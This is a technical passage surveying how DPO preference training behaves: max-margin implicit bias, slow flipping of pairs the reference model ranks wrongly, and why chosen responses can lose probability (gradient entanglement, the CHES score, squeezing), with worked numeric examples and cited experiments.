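This result also depends on the small stability constant in Adam's denominator, which is 10^−8 by default in PyTorch and which Zhang and colleagues set to zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows when this happens. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the updates change after a number of steps proportional to log(1/constant) squared, a quantity that is about 340 for the default constant. The direction of the weights changes much later, after a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/constant. A short run could therefore go through the change in the updates and still end near the max-norm direction. In a language model, individual gradient entries can be tiny from the start,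 so the constant may matter early for some parameters.

The results above assume that each step uses all the data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction instead. Preference training normally uses small batches, so no existing theorem identifies the direction it tends toward.

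Using Adam instead of plain gradient descent can change the direction in which the weights move, but pairs with small margins still contribute most to the gradient. This is because Adam rescales the summed gradient without changing each pair's share of it.

### Large steps

The 1/t law assumes steps small enough that the loss falls at every one. With larger steps, the parameters can overshoot and the loss can go up and down for a while. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Wu and Braverman, 2023) proves that on separable data, with any constant step size, the parameters still grow without limit along the maximum-margin direction while their other components converge. This result depends on the logistic loss, since large steps under the exponential loss can make training diverge.

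Step sizes large enough to make the loss oscillate can even reduce it faster overall. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) showed that once the loss is below 1/(step size), it falls steadily at a rate of about 1/(step size × t). Step sizes below about 1.4 never cause oscillation if the feature vectors have length at most 1 and training starts with all margins at zero. A developer training for T steps could instead choose a step size proportional to T, which makes the first phase unstable but brings the final loss to about 1/T². On some datasets, a run whose loss never rises can't get its loss below about 1/T. However, the proof that the direction approaches the maximum margin doesn't cover steps this large.

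Two papers from October 2026 sharpen the estimate of how long the unstable phase lasts. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that the number of steps needed to reach a small loss can be as low as a power of log(1/loss), where the power depends on the margin and on the number of independent directions in the data. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) shows that in the worst case the unstable phase lasts for a power of the logarithm of the step size. For n examples in d dimensions, that power is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2. With a thousand preference pairs it would be 998, so we can infer little about real runs from the bound. The proof is difficult because the example with the most influence on the gradient can change repeatedly. This suggests that a pair that dominates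 the gradient early, while the loss is unstable, need not be one of the eventual support pairs.

### When the features move

The feature vectors stay fixed only in the linear approximation. In a real network they change with the parameters, so the proofs need other assumptions. The best-studied case is a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all the parameters by z multiplies the output by a fixed power of z. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarises work by Lyu and Li showing that gradient descent on such networks approaches directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum Euclidean margin. Lyu and Li also saw the normalised margin grow in small image classifiers, according to *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning research.

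Gronich and Vardi show that when Adam trains deep linear networks with more than two layers at a constant learning rate, no convex measure of parameter size, such as the Euclidean length or the max norm, describes which solutions it tends towards on every dataset. The final direction depends on where training started. The speed is more predictable, because in the long run the logarithm of the loss falls at a constant rate that depends on how quickly Adam discounts past squared gradients, and hardly at all on the learning rate. If the decay parameter for squared gradients is 0.999, the smallest margin grows by about 1 every 2,000 steps.

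These results are hard to apply to fine-tuning, partly because language models are not homogeneous. A more basic obstacle is that the results describe the direction of the whole parameter vector, not just of the change made by fine-tuning. For that direction to settle, the change would have to be much larger than the pretrained parameters, which would leave little of the original model. Sasaki and Sato's linear approximation, by contrast, holds only while the change is small.

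Some of the linear theory's predictions also hold in networks. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a constant learning rate. The length of its last layer's weights grew roughly as the logarithm of training time, from 13.6 at epoch 50 to 27.5 at epoch 4,000. The training loss fell roughly as the inverse of training time, from 0.1 to 0.00003. DPO runs are usually much shorter and have less time to approach the long-run pattern, so the theory is a better guide to how margins grow and which pairs drive training than to the final direction.

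### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

Short runs and slow growth matter most for pairs that the reference model ranks in the wrong order. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c nats, the order flips only when the margin passes beta × c. For c = 20 and beta = 0.1, that margin is 2, and the pair's loss has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.13 by then. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) state as a theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the order is right exactly when the pair's loss is at most log(1 + exp(−beta × c)).

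Under the single-pair formula with beta = 0.1, a lead of 50 nats takes 18 times as long to overcome as a lead of 20 nats, and a lead of 100 nats takes about 2,600 times as long as a lead of 20. Real training can be faster, because similar pairs raise each other's margins and Adam reduces the slowdown.

Large leads are common. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured the gap between the log-probabilities that Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigns to the two responses in each pair from a version of UltraFeedback, and found a standard deviation of 46.7 nats. Differences in response length probably account for part of this spread.

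Yang and colleagues study pairs that have improved on the reference model but are still in the wrong order. They argue that DPO can become trapped there, because the gradient weight shrinks as a pair approaches the point where its order would flip. "Trapped" is too strong when the reference model favors the rejected response by only a small amount. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however wrong the reference model is, and if the rejected response leads by 20 nats, the weight is still 0.12 when the order flips. With a lead of 100 nats, the weight at that point would be 0.000045, and plain gradient descent would in practice never flip the order.

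Researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses, which made it a worse reference model, and then running DPO on other pairs. The share of pairs in the region rose from zero as margins began to grow. It then fell as some pairs flipped to the right order, but many stayed just short of flipping.

Yang and colleagues also report that 45.5% of pairs fail their condition for DPO and RLHF to be equivalent. This figure describes the policy that would be optimal for RLHF at beta = 0.1, not a model trained with DPO, and it depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average reward difference shifts the gap by only 0.20 nats, equivalent to raters choosing the better response 50.5% of the time. If raters chose it 80% of the time, the shift would be 14 nats and more pairs would be ranked correctly, though 14 nats is still small compared with a spread of 46.7.

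Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked which preference pairs each model ranked correctly. In the Pythia run, which lasted five epochs, fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly had flipped by the time held-out loss was lowest. Training mostly enlarged the margins of pairs that were already ranked correctly. The share of correctly ranked pairs improved substantially only much later.

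They also tested finished models on comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a separate preference dataset. Zephyr and Tulu 2, both DPO models with 7 billion parameters, each gave the preferred response the higher probability in 42% of cases, or 54% and 53% after adjusting for length. Zephyr had given every one of its training pairs a positive margin, but this test used new comparisons and measured the probabilities themselves rather than their change from the reference model. The low scores are therefore compatible with DPO having fit its training data, and they show that a good fit doesn't ensure that a model gives the preferred response the higher probability.

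Training for longer would flip more pairs, and a rising held-out loss alone is not a reason to stop. Soudry and colleagues proved that this loss must eventually grow with the logarithm of the number of training steps if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one held-out example. In their image classifier, it rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the error rate on the same data fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. But longer training can also worsen the text a language model generates. Chen and colleagues found that early in DPO training, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose together with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to a baseline's. As the parameters moved further from the reference model, the share of correctly ordered pairs kept rising, but GPT-4 preferred the model's responses less often.

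## Why the chosen response can lose probability along with the rejected one

The margin can widen whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. Which happens depends on how the model's parameters link the two responses. In the simplest model, no parameters link them, so the chosen response can only become more likely.

### One pair and a separate logit for every response

Take again the tabular model, which has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response to a prompt. A softmax turns the logits s into probabilities:

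p_i = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_j) over all responses j)

A DPO step on one pair moves only the chosen and rejected logits, by equal and opposite amounts. Per unit of movement, the log-probabilities change by

- 1 − (p_chosen − p_rejected) for the chosen response,
- −1 − (p_chosen − p_rejected) for the rejected response, and
- −(p_chosen − p_rejected) for every other response.

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the first change is never negative. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.1, the changes are 0.8, −1.2 and −0.2. These formulas are first-order approximations, but the conclusion holds for steps of any size. A step of size z multiplies the chosen response's probability by

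1 / ( p_chosen + p_rejected × exp(−2z) + p_others × exp(−z) )

and the denominator is never more than 1.

With several pairs for the same prompt, a chosen response can lose probability even in this model, because it counts as one of the "other" responses in every pair but its own. If A is the chosen response in many pairs, response C can lose more probability from those pairs than it gains from the one pair in which it is chosen. With a single pair, however, the chosen response can lose probability only if some parameters affect more than one response, as nearly all of a language model's parameters do.

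### The inner-product condition

Let a be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and b the gradient of the rejected response's. A step of gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction a − b. To first order, the two log-probabilities change by

- |a|² − a · b for the chosen response, and
- a · b − |b|² for the rejected response,

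both multiplied by the same positive factor (step size × beta × gradient weight). The squared length in each line is the effect of a response's own push. The dot product a · b is the side effect of the push on the other response. Subtracting the second line from the first gives |a − b|², so the gap between the log-probabilities never shrinks. The individual changes can have either sign:

| Size of a · b | Chosen response | Rejected response |
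|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Above the squared length of a, below that of b | falls | falls further |
| Above the squared length of b, below that of a | rises further | rises |

The dot product can't exceed both squared lengths, because it is never more than their average.

If a = (1, 0) and b = (1.5, 1), then |a|² = 1, a · b = 1.5 and |b|² = 3.25. The chosen response's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected one's by 1.5 − 3.25 = −1.75. The gap grows by 1.25, so the loss falls even though both responses become less likely. If the two vectors are swapped, the chosen response's log-probability rises by 1.75 and the rejected one's by 0.5.

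Both responses can lose probability only if the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's and points in a similar enough direction. In the example, halving b to (0.75, 0.5) keeps its direction but reduces a · b to 0.75, so the chosen response gains 0.25.

Beta and the margin appear only in the common factor, so they affect how fast the log-probabilities move but not their direction. The chosen response can also fall under IPO, whose squared loss pushes along the same direction a − b until the pair reaches its target. Separability doesn't cause the fall, but it can prolong any fall that occurs, because the logistic loss on separable pairs keeps widening the margin indefinitely.

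### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived this condition in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They use the term "gradient entanglement" for the way each response's change in log-probability depends on the other's gradient. In one set of experiments, they trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for one epoch on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries, and tracked the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in held-out pairs. The two rose and fell together. Over the whole run, both tended to rise in Mistral and fall in Llama, while the gap between them widened in both models. Because these are averages over pairs the models didn't train on, they don't test the condition for any particular pair.

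A smaller experiment looked for the source of the similarity between gradients. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to classify tweets by sentiment, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. They varied the words around the label:

- In the single-token version, the responses were "Positive" and "Negative".
- With a short suffix, they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment".
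- With a long suffix, the phrase "based on my judgement" followed.

The chosen response's log-probability rose in the single-token version, fell with the short suffix, and fell further with the long one. The cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients was higher in the versions where the log-probability did worse. It soon became negative for single tokens, but was positive with the short suffix and higher with the long one. In a version with extra words on both sides of the label, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words were almost parallel.

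Words that appear in both responses can lower the probability of both. Suppose that "sentiment" follows "Positive" in the chosen response with probability 0.9 and "Negative" in the rejected one with probability 0.6, and that a single alternative word has the remaining probability in each case. The gradient of a word's log-probability is 1 minus the word's probability with respect to its own logit, and minus the other word's probability with respect to the other logit. For "sentiment" and the alternative, this gives (0.1, −0.1) in the chosen response and (0.4, −0.4) in the rejected one. If the logits at this position move together in the two responses, the chosen response pushes the logit of "sentiment" up weakly and the rejected response pushes it down four times as strongly. The log-probability of "sentiment" then changes by −0.06 after "Positive" and −0.24 after "Negative".

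Yuan and colleagues prove a general version for responses that differ in one token. The differing token gains probability in the chosen response, as in the separate-logit case. Each shared token after it loses probability, so the total drop is larger when the suffix is longer. They assume that the model gives the shared tokens higher probability in the chosen response than in the rejected one. If 0.9 and 0.6 were swapped in the example, "sentiment" would gain probability in both responses.

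The tokens that both responses share before they first differ contribute nothing to the gradient, because their terms cancel. Their probabilities can still change in a real network, because the updates for later tokens alter the same weights. A long shared prefix can therefore also violate the condition, even if the responses differ only in their last token.

The GPT-2 results fit the shared-suffix explanation better than they fit the condition. When Yuan and colleagues measured the gradients, the condition for the chosen response's probability to rise held in both suffix versions, yet the probability fell. They suggest that the first-order approximation may have been too loose. The condition also ignores the other pairs in the dataset, which here use the same two responses with the labels reversed for tweets of opposite sentiment. An optimiser such as Adam would add further error because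 it doesn't move the parameters exactly along a − b. The dot product therefore explains how displacement can occur, but it didn't predict whether it would occur in this experiment.

### Token unembeddings

Razin and colleagues make the condition more specific by looking at how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector, W_z, called its unembedding, and its logit is the dot product W_z · h.

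The theory treats the hidden embeddings, like the unembeddings, as parameters that training updates directly. In a real model, a network computes the hidden embeddings, and its weights affect all of them at once. The theory also takes the limit of very small steps and describes the rate of change at one moment, not the result of a whole training run.

Take a single pair whose responses are one token each. Training changes the logits in two ways:

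- It adds a multiple of h to the chosen token's unembedding and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's.
- It moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected.

The first change alone reproduces the separate-logit case, multiplied by |h|², so it can never lower the chosen token's probability. The second change affects the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Together they make the chosen token's log-probability change at a rate proportional to

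|h|² × (1 − p_chosen + p_rejected) + (W_chosen − W_average) · (W_chosen − W_rejected)

where W_average is the average of all unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The second term is negative when moving h raises the average logit by more than the chosen token's, or lowers it by less.

In Theorem 1, Razin and colleagues multiply out this expression and identify two quantities that lower the chosen token's probability. One is W_chosen · W_rejected, which is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The other is the alignment of the remaining tokens' unembeddings with W_chosen − W_rejected, with more likely tokens counting more.

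A model with three tokens and one-dimensional vectors is enough to produce displacement. Let the unembeddings be 1 for the chosen token, 2 for the rejected token and −1 for an unseen token, and let h be 0.1. The probabilities are then about 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28. Because W_chosen − W_rejected is −1, training lowers h. That lowers the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's logit twice as fast and raises the unseen token's. After including the changes to the unembeddings, the log-probabilities change at these rates:

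| Token | Unembedding | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1 | −0.17 |
| Rejected | 2 | −1.19 |
| Unseen | −1 | +1.82 |

The chosen token falls because the easiest way to separate it from the rejected one is to move h away from both.

### Hidden embeddings and the CHES score

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position, while all positions share the same unembeddings. The gradient of one token's log-probability with respect to the unembeddings combines the hidden embedding at that position with the prediction error, a vector with a 1 for the actual token minus the predicted probabilities. The dot product of two such gradients is the product of two simpler ones:

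(error at one position · error at the other) × (h at one position · h at the other)

The expression in Theorem 3 is a sum of these products. Terms that match a position in the chosen response with one in the rejected response normally lower the chosen response's probability, while terms that match two positions within the chosen response normally raise it. These directions hold when a term's error product, which lies between −2 and 2, is positive. Razin and colleagues found that, on average, more than 69% of the error products were positive in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm.

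Replacing all the error products with 1 gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score of a pair:

CHES = H_chosen · H_rejected − |H_chosen|²

Here H_chosen is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_rejected is the same sum for the rejected response. The formula has the same form as a · b − |a|², the difference between the two sides of the inner-product condition, but uses summed embeddings instead of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no gradients.

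The CHES score treats up to 31% of the coefficients as positive when they are negative. This is a crude simplification, so the score needs an empirical test. Razin and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and ranked them by CHES score. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking: the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They trained a separate model on each subset with DPO, for one epoch at beta = 0.1, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the subset's chosen responses.

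Subsets with higher scores always ended with a larger fall or a smaller rise in the probability of their chosen responses. This probability fell sharply in the highest-scoring subset and rose in the lowest-scoring one. The same pattern appeared on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement. One was edit distance relative to length, where edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the other was the dot product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. In almost every subset selected by these measures, the chosen responses became more likely, and the few decreases in probability were small.

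Each of these runs used batches of 32 and lasted only 16 steps. Runs this short suit a theory about instantaneous rates of change, but they don't show how well the score predicts the outcome of longer training.

The score also depends heavily on length. If every hidden embedding were the same vector h, a pair with L_chosen and L_rejected tokens would have a score of

L_chosen × (L_rejected − L_chosen) × |h|²

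which is positive exactly when the rejected response is longer. Real embeddings are not identical, but they do tend to point in similar directions. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the dot products between embeddings of different responses on UltraFeedback were positive. Razin and colleagues observed that high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses, and low-scoring pairs longer chosen ones. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B, about braiding hair, had a chosen response of 268 tokens and a rejected one of 564. One of the lowest-scoring for Llama-3-8B, a recipe for crab bisque, had 508 and 16.

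Ranking pairs by difference in length might therefore have predicted much of the displacement, but the comparison did not include such a ranking. That result would be consistent with the theory, since a longer response adds more terms to its gradient, which tends to increase the gradient's norm. But "similar responses cause displacement" would then be an incomplete summary of the result. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version of the score when they filter safety data.

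### The effect of other pairs

In the free-embedding theory, pairs with different prompts interact only through the unembeddings. For single-token responses, the effect of one pair on another prompt's chosen token is proportional to the dot product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues found that this dot product was positive for every two prompts they checked in one dataset. When it is positive, the sign of the effect depends on the tokens.

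Suppose "Yes" is the chosen token for one prompt. Another pair that also prefers "Yes" raises its probability, and a pair that rejects "Yes" lowers it. A pair that doesn't involve "Yes" can lower it too. If the other pair prefers "Sure" to "Maybe", training also raises "Sure" and lowers "Maybe" for the first prompt. If "Sure" was already more likely than "Maybe" for that prompt, it gains more probability than "Maybe" loses, and some of the difference comes from "Yes".

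Tajwar and others had earlier attributed displacement partly to training on many examples and partly to limited model capacity. Neither is necessary, since Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training an 8-billion-parameter model on one prompt. But the calculation above supports the weaker claim that additional examples can make displacement worse.

### Other proposed causes

Pal and others linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance and demonstrated it in controlled settings. The tweet experiment supports this link for responses that differ early and share a long ending. Edit distance alone can't identify such pairs, because it doesn't measure where the responses differ or how probable the shared tokens are after that point. This helps explain why edit distance failed to predict displacement on UltraFeedback, where most pairs aren't small edits of each other.

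A later paper by Rafailov and others attributed displacement to the SFT stage that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues repeated their single-token runs on base models without that stage, and the chosen token still lost probability in every run. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10. SFT affected the size of the fall, but not always in the same direction. In OLMo-1B, training on "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" by 0.84 with SFT and 0.13 without it, while in Gemma-2B, training on "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" more without SFT.

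Another possible cause is the shape of the loss. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely response. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the derivative with respect to the rejected probability is 100 times as large. They regard this imbalance as the root cause of several weaknesses of DPO, including its tendency to give too much probability to responses outside the data.

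The imbalance alone can't lower the chosen response's probability. When a response's logit moves, its probability changes in proportion to its current value, so the factor of 100 disappears once the loss is written in terms of logits. Theorem 1 of Ma and colleagues confirms this for the separate-logit case, where the gradients of different logits are assumed to have equal lengths and be at right angles. DPO then changes the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, so one pair can only raise the probability of its chosen response.

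Unlikely rejected responses can still contribute to displacement if the parameters are shared. A token's prediction error is larger when the token is improbable, so an improbable rejected response tends to have a longer gradient b, which makes it easier for a · b to exceed |a|². The same condition applies to a hypothesis by Ren and Sutherland. They suggested that pushing down a rejected token moves its probability mainly to tokens that are already likely, at the chosen token's expense. But they analysed a model with a fixed hidden embedding, and Razin and colleagues proved that in that model the upward push on the chosen token always makes up for the loss.

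### Extrapolation by a restricted model

The explanations so far concern the path of gradient descent. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the best fit to the data can itself give lower probability to every response in the data. Their example has no prompt and four possible responses. For a dataset of n pairs, the reference model's probabilities are

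- 1/2 for response 0,
- 1/(2n) each for responses 1 and 2, and
- (n − 2)/(2n) for response 3.

The model can represent only two reward functions. Both give response 0 a reward of 1/2 and response 3 a reward of 0. The first gives response 1 a reward of 1 and response 2 a reward of 0, and the second does the reverse.

The pairs come from the reference model, so responses 1 and 2 are rare. With n = 10, there is about a 12% chance that neither appears in the data. In that case the two reward functions fit the data equally well, and DPO may settle on either. Suppose that it settles on the second. The resulting policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward / beta) and rescales:

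| Response | Reward | Reference | beta = 1 | beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usually chosen) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 1 (unseen) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |
| 2 (unseen) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 3 (usually rejected) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.0003 |

At beta = 0.1, responses 0 and 3 both become much less likely, though they are the only ones in the data. Almost all the probability goes to response 2, which no rater has seen. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the restricted set of reward functions. Both functions assign a reward of 1 to one of the unseen responses, so the model has to extrapolate a high reward to a response outside the data.

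If the first function is the true one, response 2 is among the worst responses and the policy is bad. The way the tie breaks therefore affects whether the displacement does harm, but response 0 loses the same probability either way. Choosing the first function would give the 94% to response 1 instead and leave the probabilities of responses 0 and 3 as they are in the table.

The pairs in this example need not be separable. Under either reward function, raters prefer response 0 to response 3 only 62% of the time, and the fitted margin between them is 0.5. Displacement can therefore occur even when the optimum is finite. Beta can't change the direction of a single gradient step, but here it determines whether the policy raises the probability of response 0 or reduces it to nearly zero.

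## Where the lost probability goes

Other responses gain whatever probability the chosen and rejected ones lose. A one-token response can lose a lot of probability, but a long response has almost none to lose. If its log-probability falls from −100 to −112, it loses less than 10^−43 of the total. The larger shifts happen in the next-token distributions, which the same training steps change after every prefix the model might write. The question for long responses is therefore which next tokens gain probability.

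Researchers have given three accounts of where the lost probability goes. Ren and Sutherland described a squeezing effect, which moves it to the token that is already most likely. The theory of Razin and colleagues predicts that it moves to tokens whose unembeddings point in a particular direction. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model in which it moves to the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

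### The squeezing effect

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the work with Sutherland, starts from a single push down on one token. The hidden embedding is fixed. If it has length 1, a gradient step of size z that lowers the log-probability of token r changes the logits by

- −z × (1 − p_r) for token r, and
- +z × p_i for every other token i.

The other logits rise because log p_r equals the token's own logit minus the log of a sum of exponentials over all tokens. Raising that sum also lowers p_r, and the quickest way to raise it is through the logit that already contributes most. Here is one step of size 1 that pushes down the last of four tokens:

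| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| 4 (pushed down) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Token 1 gains about 0.103. Only 0.008 of that comes from token 4, and the rest comes from tokens 2 and 3, which the step did not target.

After such a step, the token pushed down always loses probability, and the most likely of the other tokens always gains, because its logit rises the most. Ren describes two other patterns as tendencies. The effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked. With four equally likely tokens, the same step raises each of the three untargeted tokens from 0.25 to 0.30. Untargeted tokens also lose more when the target is unlikely. Pushing down token 2 instead of token 4 raises token 1 to 0.88, but more than four fifths of that gain comes from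 token 2.

DPO on separable pairs seems bound to run into this, because it keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already unlikely, though with a shrinking weight.

### Why the effect should cancel, and why it may not

But DPO also pushes the chosen response up. In the same context, this push adds z × (1 − p) to the chosen token's logit and subtracts z × p_i from each of the others. The two pushes together move only the chosen and rejected logits, as in the separate-logit case. If token 2 is chosen and token 4 rejected, a step of size 1 changes the probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01) to about (0.52, 0.41, 0.067, 0.003). The most likely token now loses probability, and the chosen token's probability roughly doubles.

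Razin and colleagues base their objection to the squeezing hypothesis on this cancellation. Ren accepts the calculation but points out that DPO-trained models still behave as if squeezing were happening. The thesis offers two reasons.

One reason the pushes don't fully cancel is that the contexts soon differ. Suppose the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe". Both "think" and "don't" follow the same words, so their pushes cancel as above. But the next rejected token, "believe", follows "I don't", a context where the chosen response makes no push. From there on, each push down acts alone in its own context and affects other contexts in proportion to their similarity to it.

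The other reason is that the effects of downward pushes accumulate. A prompt usually has many acceptable continuations, so the upward pushes from different examples land on different tokens and spread probability out. The downward pushes also land on different tokens, but each one moves probability to whichever token is already most likely. Ren uses this to explain why the probability of a chosen response eventually falls. The upward push on the chosen response raises its probability strongly, and the downward push on the rejected response to the same prompt lowers it more weakly. The downward pushes on the rejected responses in all the other pairs each lower it slightly, and over thousands of pairs the total becomes large. This argument counts the downward pushes from other pairs but treats their upward pushes as too local to matter, so it needs independent support.

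Ren studied a two-gram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, with 16 tokens and fixed random feature vectors. Ren drew the tokens of a chosen and a rejected sequence uniformly at random. Training only to raise the chosen sequence's probability made the next-token distributions flatter. Training also to lower the rejected sequence's probability, with equal step sizes, made them more peaked, though the most likely token sometimes changed during training.

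Pairing the pushes did not keep the distributions balanced in the experiment, but squeezing may not be the reason. Training on random tokens alone pulls each distribution towards uniform through the −z × p_i terms. In the paired run, the rejected sequence contributes the same terms with the opposite sign, so on average they cancel. This leaves random pushes up and down, with nothing to pull the logits back together. Those pushes would make the distributions more peaked even if none of them favoured the top token.

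### Measurements during DPO

Ren trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, Ren tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text, including paraphrases of both responses, answers to other prompts and ungrammatical strings of words. In one run, the log-probability of almost all of this text fell during DPO, which followed ten epochs of SFT. The log-probability of the ungrammatical strings, which resemble neither response, fell much faster than it had under SFT at the same learning rate.

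Log-probability rose for one sequence, which Ren built by taking the model's most likely next token after each prefix of the chosen response. The model would not write this argmax sequence itself, because each token is predicted from the chosen response's words and not from the earlier argmax tokens. The sequence's log-probability shows how concentrated the next-token distributions are along the chosen response.

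Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, put numbers on the same pattern. They trained Pythia-410M with DPO on about 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF for five epochs at beta = 0.1:

| Text | Change in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| Chosen responses | −11.90 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 |
| Argmax sequence | +5.85 |
| Remainder of the distribution | −24.76 |

The last row must be an average over the tracked responses, because all other responses together can't become billions of times less likely while the total probability stays at one. In a separate comparison, the log-probability of text unrelated to the prompt fell by 27.55 nats, more than that of the rejected responses, which the loss was pushing down. The gap between chosen and rejected responses widened by 14.45 nats, which is a margin of only 1.4.

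The size of these falls is uncertain. In their sensitivity tests, Mouiche and Bahi report a fall of 4.84 nats for the chosen responses under standard DPO, with the same model, dataset and training budget. The size also varies between models. On HH-RLHF, the chosen responses fell by 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5-7B and by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. But LLaMA-7B's rejected responses fell by only 0.88 nats, so DPO widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses by less than 1 nat. The model had hardly learned the preferences, so this run is weak evidence that it resists displacement.

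If squeezing causes the general fall, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren tested this by including them in the SFT stage, and other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. Mouiche and Bahi repeated the test on Pythia-410M. The log-probability of unrelated text fell by 20.27 nats instead of 27.55, as squeezing predicts, but that of the chosen responses fell by 12.20 nats, slightly more than without the extra training. With their own method, which weakens the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose by about 1 nat. This is consistent with squeezing, but also with the inner-product condition, because a weaker push on the rejected response has a smaller side effect on the chosen one.

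### Tokens aligned with the difference

The cancellation calculation holds the hidden embedding fixed. When training can move it, a token's gain depends on its unembedding. Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues covers a single pair with one-token responses. The log-probability of any unseen token z changes at a rate proportional to

W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected) + c

where c is the same for every unseen token. The token's current probability does not affect how it ranks against the others, so an unlikely token can have the fastest-growing log-probability. Of two equally aligned tokens, though, the more likely one gains more probability.

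The three-token example in the previous section shows how training can shift probability to the opposite of the chosen answer. Its unembeddings can be read as a scale of negation, with "No" (chosen) at 1, "Never" (rejected) at 2 and "Yes" (unseen) at −1. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training moves the hidden embedding towards less negation, which raises the probability of "Yes", the token furthest in that direction.

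Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but a similar argument applies. Razin and colleagues split W_chosen − W_rejected into a part along W_chosen and a part at right angles to it. If the two tokens are similar, subtraction removes much of what they share, and the part at right angles can be the larger of the two. Tokens that align with that part gain probability, even if their meanings are unrelated to the chosen token's. They found that this part was often relatively large in the models they tested.

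The single-prompt experiments from the first section show the consequences. The table adds four cases to the two given there. For each, it lists the chosen token's starting and lowest probabilities during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. An underscore stands for a leading space.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
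|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | _Yes, _yes | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | _No | Yes, _Yes, _yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | _Yes, _yes | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, _No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, _yes, _Yes | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, _Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

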